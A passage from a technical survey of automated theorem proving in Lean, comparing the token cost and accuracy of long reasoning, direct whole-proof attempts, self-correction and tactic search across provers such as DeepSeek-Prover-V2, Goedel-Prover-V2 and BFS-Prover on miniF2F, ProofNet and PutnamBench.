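- **PutnamBench:** George Tsoukalas, who checks submissions for the benchmark's leaderboard, ran the same tool on the 671B model's 49 proofs, and all of them passed. He also found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. With those two corrected, the total fell to 47 out of 657, which is the figure that Leang and colleagues use in their 2026 comparison.

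Tsoukalas checked only the 49 submitted proofs, so the 671B model's direct-mode total of 16 is uncorrected. Any invalid proofs among those 16 would increase reasoning's advantage, so the main PutnamBench result seems reliable.

The thread doesn't give a corrected figure for the 7B model's total of 23. If only the two published proofs were bad, direct mode would still lead by 21 to 11. If the proofs of all 13 problems that the larger model couldn't solve were bad, direct mode would have 10 and reasoning mode 11. The bug could therefore explain the entire apparent exception. The 7B model did better with reasoning on each of the other benchmarks, so it is rather unlikely that direct mode has a real advantage of this size on PutnamBench.

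In their revised paper, Ren and colleagues also describe a CombiBench proof that relied on contradictory assumptions in the problem's formal statement. Lean correctly accepted the proof, since anything follows from a contradiction, but it didn't solve the intended problem. The totals are only between 8 and 12, so even one such proof changes them noticeably.

### Filling in missing steps

The result is less favourable to reasoning on a different kind of task. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether provers could fill gaps in proofs that people had already planned. For example, a mathematician might write the main steps of a convergence proof in Lean and leave a `sorry` wherever a step still needs justifying.

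To make the gaps realistic, the benchmark's 4,937 theorems were taken from existing Lean proofs about optimisation and probability in machine learning. A tool written for this purpose records the proof state before and after a line of a proof, then turns the transition between the two into a separate theorem. It can also do this with several lines at once, which gives harder problems. In one of the theorems, the prover has to show that a‖x − y‖ is at least 0. It is told that a is positive, along with several facts it doesn't need.

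Yang and colleagues tested provers including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and found that prompting for a chain of thought did not make the provers better at completing short subgoals and often made them less efficient. They suggest that provers trained on competition problems overthink these subgoals and explore arguments that the task doesn't require.

The benchmark's make-up fits this explanation. In 3,924 of the theorems, or 79%, the missing part was a single line in the original proof, and in the rest it was three or five lines. For its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is prompted to write a detailed plan with intermediate lemmas, which is of little use when the whole proof is one line.

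But a one-line proof isn't always easy to find. The line may use an obscure theorem, and the prover has to pick out the relevant facts from a long list of assumptions. About 31% of the problems require specific earlier results from Mathlib or the project's own library. Reasoning may not help much with these, as it didn't help much with the factual questions Zhao and colleagues tested.

The effects of shortness and library knowledge are hard to separate here, because a single line is often just a call to the right theorem. If shortness is the main reason, reasoning should become more useful as the missing part grows from one line to five. But five lines is still short compared with many competition proofs, so a weak trend within FormalML would be little evidence against the PutnamBench results.

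The FormalML result is easier to reconcile with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's scores if reasoning mainly helps with planning. The 7B prover that filled the gaps in DeepSeek-V3's sketches during training apparently worked in direct mode. Ren and colleagues report that the two models together solved about 90% of miniF2F's validation problems, nearly as many as the finished 671B model. The figure isn't comparable with a test score, because the problems were used in training and the system could return to them over many rounds. But it suggests that a prover with a good plan can do much of the detailed work without long reasoning.

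## Comparisons at equal token cost

A reasoned attempt costs about ten times as much as a direct one, so giving both modes the same number of attempts doesn't show how best to spend a fixed amount of computing. Ren and colleagues measured how many tokens DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes per attempt on miniF2F's test problems, on average:

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 443 | 4,488 | 10.1 |
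| 671B | 762 | 6,752 | 8.9 |

Multiplying these averages by the number of attempts turns the published scores into a comparison by cost.

### The better mode depends on the budget

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EconProver*, did this for the 7B model and found that eight direct attempts beat one reasoned attempt, with fewer tokens. Adding their scores to those of Ren and colleagues gives a fuller picture:

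| Attempts per problem | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 direct | 3,544 | 63.1% |
| 1 reasoned | 4,488 | 58.6% |
| 16 direct | 7,100 | 65.6% |
| 32 direct | 14,200 | 68.0% |
| 16 reasoned | 72,000 | 73.0% |
| 32 reasoned | 144,000 | 75.6% |
| 1,024 direct | 453,000 | 73.2% |
| 8,192 direct | 3,600,000 | 75.0% |

At about 4,000 tokens, direct mode leads by 4.5 points. But 32 reasoned attempts solve more problems than 1,024 direct ones with less than a third of the tokens, and slightly more than 8,192 direct ones with about 4% of the tokens. Reasoning overtakes direct mode at around 36,000 tokens, or eight reasoned attempts, though this is a rough estimate from interpolating between the scores.

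This is the change of winner that the break-even formula predicts for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems.

For the 671B model, one reasoned attempt uses about as many tokens as nine direct ones and solves 61.9%. Ren and colleagues report direct scores for 1 attempt (59.5%) and 32 attempts (73.8%), but not for eight. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so the score for eight must be at least 62.7%, the value on a straight line between the two published scores. It is probably nearer 68%, the value if each doubling of attempts adds the same amount. The same method gives 63.0% for the 7B model, very close to the measured 63.1%. Direct mode therefore very likely solves more at this budget too.

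With more tokens, the large model does much better in reasoning mode than in direct mode. Its 32 reasoned attempts use about 216,000 tokens and solve 82.4% of the problems, while 1,024 direct attempts use 780,000 tokens and solve 76.7%. Even 8,192 direct attempts, which use more than 6 million tokens, solve only 78.3%.

These totals assume that the prover makes every attempt. In practice it can stop as soon as Lean accepts a proof, which reduces token use in both modes. With reasoning, the 7B model leaves 24.4% of problems unsolved after 32 attempts, and the tokens used on those problems alone come to about 35,000 per problem when averaged over the whole benchmark. The equivalent figure for 1,024 direct attempts is 121,000, so stopping early doesn't remove reasoning's advantage. However, the averages may understate how many tokens reasoning uses on hard problems, since models tend to write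 more on those.

The crossover comes much later on ProofNet. Li and colleagues report that the 7B model uses roughly 500 tokens per attempt there in direct mode and 7,000 in reasoning mode. In Ren and colleagues' results, 128 direct attempts (64,000 tokens) solve 23.1% of the problems, and 32 reasoned attempts (224,000 tokens) solve 23.0%. With 128 reasoned attempts (about 900,000 tokens) the model reaches 25.4%, while 1,024 direct attempts (about 510,000 tokens) reach 24.7%. A small prover on textbook problems therefore gains little from reasoning until the token budget is very large, perhaps because many of these problems depend on knowing the right part of Mathlib.

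Reasoning gains the advantage much sooner on PutnamBench, at least for the 671B model, which solved 22 problems with 32 reasoned attempts and 16 with 1,024 direct ones. The direct attempts would use fewer tokens in total only if a reasoned attempt used more than 32 times as many tokens as a direct one.

### Why direct attempts run out of ideas

Li and colleagues also examined why extra direct attempts help so little. They split the first 20 tokens of each proof by the 7B model into overlapping groups of three. Eight attempts contained 74.3% of the distinct groups found in 512 attempts. The opening largely determined the rest of the proof, so many later attempts repeated an approach that had already failed.

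To make the attempts more varied, they trained eight short prefixes, which are adjustable inputs placed before the problem. They sorted the training problems into eight levels by how often the prover solved them, and trained one prefix mostly on each level. With 16 direct attempts, two per prefix, the score on miniF2F rose from 65.6% to 70.5%. Ordinary direct mode would probably need more than 100 attempts to match that. Prefixes trained on random groups of problems scored 68.9%, so most of the gain didn't depend on sorting by difficulty.

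Reasoning's advantage at large budgets may therefore come partly from direct attempts being too similar. Better sampling could move the crossover to a higher budget, although 70.5% is still well below what the same model achieves with 32 reasoned attempts.

### A general model with its reasoning left empty

Ma and colleagues found no crossover for the general reasoning model they tested, because direct mode matched reasoning mode on miniF2F and ProofNet at up to 32 attempts while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. They also compared several parallel direct attempts with a single reasoned one, using Lean to pick out the valid proofs. The direct attempts reached the same accuracy with a quarter of the total tokens and a seventh of the wait, measured by the length of the longest attempt.

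The general model's lack of training in Lean may explain why its result differed from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, since exploring the mathematics first won't help much if the hard part is writing code that compiles. The size of the budget can't explain the difference, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reasoning mode was well ahead by 32 attempts. Ma and colleagues leave the reason open. Scores were low in general. They note that even OpenAI's o1 scored only 30% on miniF2F, and that every method did poorly on ProofNet.

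The experiment also removed only the exploration, since the model could still write out a solution. Training to reason seems to have helped even with reasoning turned off, because the model did far better in both modes than Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no such training.

Ma and colleagues compared the two modes on ordinary mathematics by cutting off each attempt at the same number of tokens. With 700 tokens, direct mode scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, a set of school competition problems, and reasoning mode scored 28.9%. A limit this tight puts reasoning mode at a disadvantage because it has to answer before it finishes exploring. At around 3,500 tokens, reasoning mode did better with a single attempt, but direct mode did better with two or more.

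### Training a prover to choose when to reason

If reasoning helps only on some problems, a prover could save tokens by using it only there. Li and colleagues first checked how the benefit varies with difficulty, using the 7B DeepSeek prover and miniF2F's validation problems. Reasoning helped modestly on the algebra and number theory problems from MATH, and much more on those from the AMC, AIME and IMO. Of the problems below IMO level that the prover solved, it could solve about 83% in direct mode. That share may overstate how well direct mode works on new problems, since Ren and colleagues used the validation problems in training.

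A stronger prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, shows a similar gain from reasoning but uses more tokens to get it. With 32 attempts on miniF2F, it solved 84.4% in reasoning mode and 75.8% in direct mode. The reasoned attempts averaged 12,300 tokens and the direct ones about 500, a ratio of 25. On ProofNet, it solved 28.5% with reasoning and 24.7% without, at a token ratio of 30. Both comparisons give the two modes the same number of attempts. Using equal tokens on miniF2F would take nearly 800 direct attempts for every 32 reasoned ones.

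Goedel-Prover-V2's direct mode does about as well as the 7B DeepSeek prover's reasoning mode, using around a ninth of the tokens. Better training can evidently replace much of the reasoning at inference.

To teach the DeepSeek prover to choose, Li and colleagues sorted training problems by whether it could solve them in direct mode. They then built 15,000 pairs of responses, each with a direct proof and a reasoned one. For problems that direct mode could solve, the direct proof was the preferred response, and for the rest it was the reasoned one. They trained the prover on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

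−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a fixed copy of the model from before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises from its value before training. β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in this ratio.

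The results on miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, were:

| Version | Problems solved | Average tokens per attempt | How often it reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 68.0% | 443 | 0% |
| Prompt only | 71.7% | 1,433 | 18.1% |
| Trained to choose | 75.4% | 1,186 | 14.8% |
| Always reasoning | 75.8% | 4,488 | 100% |

The trained version lost 0.4 points, or one problem out of 244, while reasoning on 14.8% of problems. Li and colleagues say it needs only 15% of the tokens of constant reasoning, but its average of 1,186 tokens is 26% of the 4,488 used by constant reasoning. The 15% figure is close to the share of problems on which the model reasoned. If its direct attempts still averaged 443 tokens, its reasoned ones must have averaged about 5,500, which is more than 4,488, as expected if the model saves reasoning for harder problems.

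This is still a very good result with the corrected figure. The 32 attempts used about 38,000 tokens per problem, which is close to the estimated crossover. Either fixed mode would solve around 70% of problems there, so choosing when to reason adds roughly 5 percentage points at this budget.

The saving would be smaller for a prover that stops at its first valid proof. Such a prover uses most of its tokens on problems it never solves, where it presumably reasons most often. Choosing the direct mode on an easy problem saves some of the tokens in only one or two reasoned attempts rather than in all 32 attempts.

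Li and colleagues also combined the choice of mode with the trained prefixes. Their version of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 84.0% of miniF2F with 16 attempts averaging 2,900 tokens, compared with 84.4% for 32 attempts averaging 12,300, and they report that it used 12% of the tokens. Halving the number of attempts halves token use, and the shorter attempts cut it by a further factor of about four.

General models show the same kind of waste when every problem gets the same number of attempts. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested four models on seven benchmarks with three ways of picking the final answer. For each combination, they found the number of attempts that gave the best overall accuracy, then the smallest number each question needed to reach its own best accuracy. In 78 of the 84 combinations, the average question needed less than half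 the attempts it got.

The waste in formal proof is probably different in kind, because Lean lets a prover stop early on easy problems but doesn't show which of the others are hopeless. Wang and colleagues count a question that the model never answers correctly as needing one attempt, because more attempts don't help. They trained a small predictor to estimate, from the model's internal activity before it starts writing, how many attempts each question needs. A similar predictor might help provers.

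### Repairing a failed proof or starting again

A prover can also use tokens to fix a proof it has already written. In self-correction, Goedel-Prover-V2 uses Lean's error messages to revise a failed proof, for up to two further rounds. In Li and colleagues' tests on miniF2F with 32 attempts, this raised the 8B version's score from 84.4% to 86.0% and its token use from 12,300 to 19,700 per attempt.

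Leang and colleagues argue for fresh restarts instead. Their 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover makes independent attempts and never sees its earlier errors. They compared it with Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on PutnamBench's 672 problems:

| Method | Attempts | Tokens written per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras, restarts | 32 | 0.6 million | 48 |
| Pythagoras, restarts | 64 | 1.2 million | 59 |
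| Goedel, self-correction | 32 | 2.0 million | 57 |
| Goedel, self-correction | 184 | 11.7 million | 86 |
| Pythagoras, restarts | 1,024 | 19.2 million | 88 |

(The token totals here multiply the number of attempts by Leang and colleagues' average lengths, which come from the two largest runs.)

At small budgets, restarts use tokens more efficiently than self-correction. Leang and colleagues describe self-correction as more efficient because it solved 57 problems in 32 attempts, while restarts solved 48. But a self-corrected attempt has three rounds and uses over three times as many tokens as a restart, and 64 restarts solve slightly more problems than 32 self-corrected attempts, with fewer tokens. At the largest budgets, though, self-correction comes within two problems of restarts and generates about 40% less text.

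The two methods also use different models, so the table can't show which method is better. Without self-correction, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 43 problems in 32 attempts, five fewer than Pythagoras-Prover. More restarts did little for it. *Compile to Compress* reports that it solved only 41 problems with 256 fresh attempts, on a slightly different version of PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2 therefore seems to benefit a lot from repair, and much of the success of restarts in the table probably comes from Pythagoras-Prover's training.

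Token counts are generally a poor guide to cost when models differ. *DreamProver* (2026), an agent that builds a library of reusable lemmas, generates 55% to 76% fewer output tokens than Goedel-Prover-V2 across three areas of mathematics. But it runs on GPT-5.3-Codex, and a token from a large commercial model can cost far more than one from an open prover.

Leang and colleagues give an example of how repair can fail. The task in problem A4 of the 1966 Putnam is to prove that the nth positive integer that isn't a perfect square is n plus √n rounded to the nearest integer. A valid proof groups the values of n into blocks on which the rounded root stays the same. In one failed proof, Goedel-Prover-V2 splits the problem at n = 16 and then tries to derive a contradiction from n > 16, which is impossible. Error messages can help a model fix a wrong lemma name, but they are less likely to make it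 abandon a plan like this. After a restart, the model can choose a different plan.

### Effective token complexity

Leang and colleagues also argue that counting tokens makes repair look cheaper than it is. When a transformer writes a token, its attention layers compare that token with everything already in the context. With m tokens of input, the first new token needs m + 1 comparisons, the second m + 2, and so on. Writing a tokens takes a total of

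ETC(m, a) = ma + a(a + 1)/2

They call this the effective token complexity. The first term is the cost of looking back at the input, and the second is the cost of looking back at the output so far. In self-correction the input includes the failed proof and its errors, so m is much larger in later rounds. The figures for PutnamBench are:

| Attempt | Input tokens | Tokens written | ETC | Comparisons per token written |
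|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel, first round | 285 | 18,368 | 174 million | 9,500 |
| Goedel, second round | 7,839 | 21,639 | 404 million | 18,700 |
| Goedel, third round | 8,309 | 23,836 | 482 million | 20,200 |
| Pythagoras, restart | 285 | 18,742 | 181 million | 9,700 |

A token in the third round takes about twice as many comparisons as one in the first. In total, 184 self-corrected attempts take 195 billion comparisons. The 1,024 restarts take 185 billion, about 5% fewer, although they produce 63% more tokens.

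The actual compute lies between the two measures. Attention accounts for only part of a transformer's compute, and the rest is the same for every token, however long the context is. Leang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a worst case. It assumes that every layer attends to the whole context, which many newer models don't do, and it leaves out model size and the efficiency of the software that runs the model.

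The same formula widens the gap between long reasoning and direct attempts. Assuming a prompt of 300 tokens, a reasoned attempt by the 7B DeepSeek prover has an ETC of 11.4 million and a direct attempt 0.23 million, so one reasoned attempt is equivalent to 49 direct ones rather than ten. Direct mode would keep its lead up to larger budgets, and the two modes would be about level at 1,024 direct attempts, which have the same ETC as 21 reasoned ones. Reasoning would still do better at the largest budgets, since 32 reasoned attempts slightly outperform 8,192 direct ones at about a fifth of the ETC.

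### Repair without a long context

A model can correct its proofs without seeing the full history of its attempts. *Compile to Compress* trained Goedel-Prover-V2-32B to repair proofs from only the problem, the latest failed proof and its error messages. At each step, a search program chooses at random among starting a new proof and repairing any of the earlier failed ones.

With 256 attempts per problem, this version solved 104 PutnamBench problems and generated 476 million tokens over the whole benchmark. The original prover, making only fresh attempts, solved 41 and generated 925 million. The published averages and totals are slightly inconsistent, but both show that the version using repair generated far fewer tokens. A control version with extra training on complete proofs but not on repairs solved 44, so more training alone doesn't explain the gain.

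The average attempt also shrank, from 10,146 tokens to 3,555. A model given a failed proof and its errors apparently needs much less exploration to write the next proof. The average input grew from about 340 tokens to 3,560, but the ETC per attempt still fell by about two-thirds. This is fairly strong evidence that compiler feedback can replace part of a long chain of thought on hard problems, at a lower ETC.

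On miniF2F, the repairing version solved 84.4% of the problems, the same as the original with 64 attempts, but wrote 20% more tokens. *Compile to Compress* also split miniF2F by difficulty and compared using only fresh attempts with using only continuous repair, with the retrained prover for both. On the 26 medium problems, fresh attempts solved 20 and repair solved 16. On the 38 hard problems, fresh attempts solved 4, repair solved 5, and a random mixture of the two solved 7. Adding a model that estimates which failures are worth repairing raised this to 10. These numbers are small, and the definition of "hard" puts fresh attempts at a disadvantage, because the hard problems were those the original prover had failed to solve in 64 fresh attempts.

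A mixture makes sense because success depends heavily on the starting proof. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and ran five separate repairs from each, with up to 32 steps per repair. Success varied more between starting proofs than between repairs of the same proof. A prover that uses its whole budget on one bad draft may therefore end up without a valid proof.

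*OProver* (2026) fixed the number of proofs written per problem and varied how many went into each chain of repairs. Its prover, like the one in *Compile to Compress*, is shown only its latest failure. On four benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet, chains of 16 rounds were best once the budget was large enough. On PutnamBench, with 256 proofs per problem, 32 chains of eight rounds solved 11.3% and 16 chains of 16 rounds solved 10.7%. The difference is about four problems, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The budget also counts proofs, not tokens, so longer chains would use fewer tokens if repairs are shorter than fresh attempts, as they were in *Compile to Compress*.

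If only the latest failure is kept, the model can lose track of what it has already tried. *h1* (2026), a system that runs a model in a loop with Lean, instead lets the context grow while the model works on a proof, and caches it to avoid reprocessing the same text. When a final check rejects the proof, another model summarizes what has been proved, which approaches failed and which lemmas were useful. The first model then continues from its current file and this summary, so it can use what was learned from earlier attempts without attending to all of their text.

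## Comparisons between provers built in different ways

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes whole proofs in both of its modes, so comparing the two modes can't show whether long reasoning works better than searching for a proof one tactic at a time. Most of the evidence on this question comes from separate systems, which differ in many ways besides whether they write reasoning.

### What else differs between systems

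Model size has a large effect. *Kimina-Prover Preview* gives results for three models that all reason at length. With 1,024 attempts on miniF2F, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 61.9% of the problems, the 7B version 70.8% and the 72B version 77.9%.

Training can matter even more. BFS-Prover is a search-based prover from ByteDance that writes no reasoning. Its first 7B version scored 73.0% on miniF2F, and its second scored 82.4% with the same search method. Neither score comes with a stated compute budget, but better training probably explains most of the gain.

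Provers are also tested on different versions of the benchmark. The Kimina team corrected eight unsolvable problems in miniF2F before testing, which can give its prover an advantage of up to 3.3 percentage points over one tested on the original version.

The most troublesome difference is how researchers count attempts. A whole-proof prover's budget is the number of complete outputs it generates. A search program calls the model once for each tactic, so its budget is a product of several settings. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025), for example, multiplies the number of search restarts by the number of tactic calls per search. *BFS-Prover* (2025) reports a best fixed-budget result of 70.8%, using 2,048 × 2 × 600, or about 2.5 million, calls.

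The main chart in *Kimina-Prover Preview* measures both tactic-by-tactic search and long-reasoning provers by the number of queries to the model. A ten-token tactic counts the same as a 10,000-token reasoned attempt, which makes search appear to use far more compute than it does. Other scores are labelled "accumulative", which apparently means that a problem counts as solved if any of several runs solved it, and these scores can't be converted into token counts.

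### Early attempts to add thoughts

In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2025) added short thoughts to a prover that worked one tactic at a time. They showed GPT-4 about 52,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs, each with the correct tactic, and asked for a sentence or two of reasoning that could have led to that tactic. They then trained a 7B model to write such a thought before each tactic, and trained it further on its own successful proofs.

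The study also included a control that few later studies have matched, in which a second copy of the same base model went through the same kind of self-training without thoughts. With 32 attempts on miniF2F, the copy with thoughts solved 34.0% and the one without solved 30.7%. On a stronger base model, the scores were about 45.5% and 43.0%. The thoughts seem to have helped, although some of the gain may come from GPT-4's knowledge of mathematics.

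The gain per token is less certain. In the published examples, a thought of 50 words or more often comes before a tactic of a few tokens, so a step with a thought could easily use ten times as many tokens. The model with thoughts solved 21.7% in one attempt, while a model trained only on tactics solved 27.0% in eight. But by 64 attempts the tactics-only model had almost stopped improving, at 30.3%, and the model with thoughts had reached 36.1%. This looks similar to the crossover between direct and reasoning mode in DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

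Thoughts also worked badly with the usual search method. Best-first search always continues from the state with the highest score, which is based on the probability the model assigned to its own output. Once the output includes a thought, this score partly measures how predictable the prose is. Under best-first search, the model with thoughts solved 26.2% of problems and the model without them solved 30.7%. Thoughts helped only when Lin and colleagues switched to sampling separate proofs, each built step by step.

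Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MA-LoT*, moved to whole proofs and longer reasoning. They trained a model on long chains of thought about general maths and science questions, then on Lean proofs with a placeholder where the reasoning would go. The model saw no examples of long reasoning about Lean, but it produced such reasoning when they switched reasoning on for the test. If a proof failed, a corrector tried to repair it using Lean's errors.

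The main result on miniF2F is 61.07% (149 problems), compared with 55.33% (135 problems) for Goedel-Prover, the whole-proof model used as the starting point. Reasoning alone, with 32 attempts, added six problems, bringing the total to 141. Replacing half of those attempts with two rounds of correction added another eight, so correction contributed more than reasoning.

The reasoning version's six-problem gain may be partly due to its extra training. In a test on another base model, the base model solved 113 problems. The trained system solved 126 with reasoning and 120 with reasoning switched off, so about half of the gain remained without reasoning text.

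Wang and colleagues also gave the Goedel baseline more attempts, to match the GPU time of the full system. The baseline's score rose to 58.2%, which cut the full system's lead to seven problems.

*MA-LoT* reports a large lead over tree search, but the lead depends on the search budget. InternLM2.5-StepProver, the tree-search prover in the comparison, scored 50.7% with 38,400 tactic calls. With 128 times as many calls, it scored 65.9%, higher than MA-LoT.

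Lean-STaR and MA-LoT are now mainly of historical interest. Kimina's 1.5B model solves 42.6% of miniF2F in one attempt, close to Lean-STaR's best score of 46.3% with 64 attempts. MA-LoT's outputs averaged 658 tokens, which is very short by later standards. The 7B DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves 68.0% in direct mode with 32 attempts of about 443 tokens each.

### Kimina-Prover's training curve

Kimina-Prover seems to offer more direct evidence that longer reasoning helps. During reinforcement learning, its average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to more than 10,000, and its pass@32 on miniF2F rose from 61.8% to nearly 69%. The team presents this as evidence that formal reasoning improves with more computation at test time.

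The curve can't support that conclusion by itself, because every point on it is a different model. Between the first and last points, the prover was trained on many thousands of checked attempts. It presumably got better at Lean syntax, recalling theorems and choosing tactics, all of which would raise the score even if its outputs had stayed at 2,500 tokens. Accuracy also didn't follow length closely, as it jumped and fell back repeatedly in the middle of training.

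The causation could also run the other way, since a model that has learned to attempt harder proofs needs more text to write them, especially if it drafts them in its reasoning first, as Kimina-Prover does. The length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO is a less likely explanation, because the loss printed in *Kimina-Prover Preview* doesn't divide by length.

The team could have tested this by capping the finished model's reasoning at 2,500 tokens. If the score had stayed near 69%, the extra length would have been a by-product of training.

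The published scores allow a rough comparison at equal token use. At the start of training, 32 attempts used about 80,000 tokens per problem. The finished model uses that many in eight attempts, and its pass@8 is 65.2%. With the same number of tokens, then, training adds about 3.4 points. The rest of the 7-point improvement on the chart, about half, came from using four times as many tokens.

The results for general models show that long reasoning alone isn't enough to produce formal proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini can solve all 15 of miniF2F's AIME problems in ordinary language, but with 32 attempts in Lean, Gemini proved two of them and o3-mini proved one. Kimina-Prover proved seven with the same number of attempts.

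### Search with little or no written reasoning

In the rival design, a search program does the exploring. The best-known example is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that earlier mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

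Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt the design at a much smaller scale and released all of its parts. Their search closely follows AlphaProof's and repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the theorem, the program moves down the tree of proof states. At each state it favours tactics that have looked good so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a state it hasn't explored, the model proposes about six tactics. Lean runs them immediately, and the program discards any that fail.
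3. The model also estimates how many steps remain. The program passes this estimate back up the tree, where it affects later choices.

If a tactic splits a goal in two, as induction does, the program can work on each part separately. Successful proofs go back into the training data, and the reward is higher for shorter proofs.

NanoProof limits each tactic to 24 tokens, which leaves no room for written reasoning. The published descriptions of AlphaProof don't mention any written reasoning, and DeepMind describes a separate experiment with a system that reasons in ordinary language.

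AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 IMO, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand. The solutions took up to three days, during which the system kept training on variations of the problem. This result is the strongest evidence that search can find difficult proofs without a long chain of thought.

Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in total, including its tests on miniF2F. Part of that was training on variations of each problem, which took 500 days on one of Google's AI chips per problem. By the same estimates, this training used about 100 times as much computing for a single problem as NanoProof used in total.

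NanoProof has 1 billion parameters and solves 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 searches. Kimina's 1.5B model solves 56.2% in 32 attempts, but it started from a pretrained maths model and learned from the outputs of a 72B teacher, whereas NanoProof was trained from scratch. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how search and reasoning compare as methods.

BFS-Prover-V2 is a better test because it starts from a strong pretrained model. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a best-first search that corrects for length so that long proofs aren't at too much of a disadvantage. The model proposes three tactics at a time and makes no separate estimate of the distance to a proof. The usage example for the earlier version, ByteDance's *BFS Prover V1 7B*, shows how little that model writes. Given the assumption x = y + 2 and the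 goal x − 1 = y + 1, it replies with just `simp [h]`.

The prover learned by attempting about 3 million machine-translated problems, with roughly 10 million searches in each round. Xin and colleagues dropped two kinds of tactics from the successful proofs before training on them. Tactics to which the model already gave very high probability added little to training, and those with very low probability were often needlessly complicated. Whenever progress stalled, they used the current prover to solve all the old problems again and trained a fresh model on a small selection of the new proofs. Scores dipped before passing the previous peak.

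At 7 billion parameters, the results on miniF2F are remarkably close to those of a reasoning prover:

| 7B prover | How it works | Budget per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover | Search, no reasoning | 2.5 million tactics | 70.8% |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled | Long reasoning | 1,024 attempts | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, direct | Whole proof | 8,192 attempts | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, reasoning | Long reasoning | 8,192 attempts | 82.0% |
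| BFS-Prover-V2 | Search, no reasoning | Not stated | 82.4% |

BFS-Prover-V2 solves one more problem than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does in reasoning mode. The 32B version scores 86.1%, slightly below the 671B DeepSeek prover's 88.9%. On ProofNet, the 32B version scores 41.4%, compared with 37.1% for the 671B model with 1,024 attempts. Immediate feedback from Lean may be more useful than a long plan on problems that depend on knowing Mathlib.

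One of Xin and colleagues' examples shows how seeing Lean's response can help a prover. The problem, from the 1984 AIME, is to find f(84), where f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1,000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) for n < 1,000. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 works through the values one by one in more than 2,000 lines. BFS-Prover-V2 needs only one line, `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which tells Lean to apply the two rules repeatedly. The example is hand-picked, but a prover that can try a powerful tactic and see the result has less reason to do the calculation itself.

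The system's best score, 95.1% on miniF2F, comes from combining search with a planner, the general reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini divides the theorem into smaller claims, several copies of the prover search for a proof of one claim at a time, and Gemini revises the plan if they get stuck. Adding the planner raised the 32B prover's score by 9 points. Some of that gain may come from extra search, since the budgets aren't stated, but it fits the earlier evidence that reasoning is most useful for planning.

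### Search inside the text

The Kimina team responds to advocates of search-based provers that a reasoning model also searches. They say that its long text "implicitly flattens the step-wise search" into one output, and that the model itself determines what to explore and how.

Long chain-of-thought reasoning has advantages over tactic search. A search program tries a fixed number of tactics at each proof state and compares states by a fixed formula. A model writing text can write 20 tokens about one idea and 2,000 about another. It can also reason about things other than tactics, such as whether a stronger claim would be easier to prove by induction, or what happens when n = 3.

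A model that reasons in a long chain of thought has to predict the goals that a search program gets directly from Lean. Failed branches also stay in the model's context, while a search program returns to an earlier state.

The Kimina-Prover team cites how few samples the model needs as evidence for its design. Counting samples favours that design, but the model may also need fewer tokens. BFS-Prover and the distilled 7B Kimina model both solve 70.8% of miniF2F, and both are based on versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the Kimina model generates about 10,000 tokens per attempt, as its teacher does, its 1,024 attempts use roughly 10 million tokens. BFS-Prover's 2.5 million tactics would use the same number at about four tokens each, and most tactics are probably longer.

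This is the fairest comparison the published scores allow, but it still isn't very fair. The Kimina model was trained using a much larger teacher model and tested with eight problems corrected. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to read a proof state before each tactic and the increasing compute needed for attention as a text gets longer. BFS-Prover-V2 later gained more than 9 points without generating any reasoning, so the comparison may mostly reflect how well each team had trained its model by early 2025.

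### What a fair test would need

No one appears to have trained a search prover and a long-reasoning prover from the same base model on the same data. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute.

*LeanTree* (2025) compared several ways of running a single model, Llemma-7B. Writing one tactic at a time without seeing the proof state worked worse than writing the whole proof at once. Showing the model the proof state improved the results. The benefit of working step by step therefore seems to come from Lean's feedback. However, the model had no training in long reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test whether such reasoning would make up for the lack of feedback.

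A proper test would use one base model and one set of problems, give each design the same amount of training compute, and compare them at equal total compute, including the time Lean spends running tactics. Without such a test, the scores support only the conclusion that a well-trained 7B prover doesn't need long reasoning to solve more than 80% of miniF2F. They don't show that search uses less compute, because nobody has published how much compute BFS-Prover-V2's best results required.

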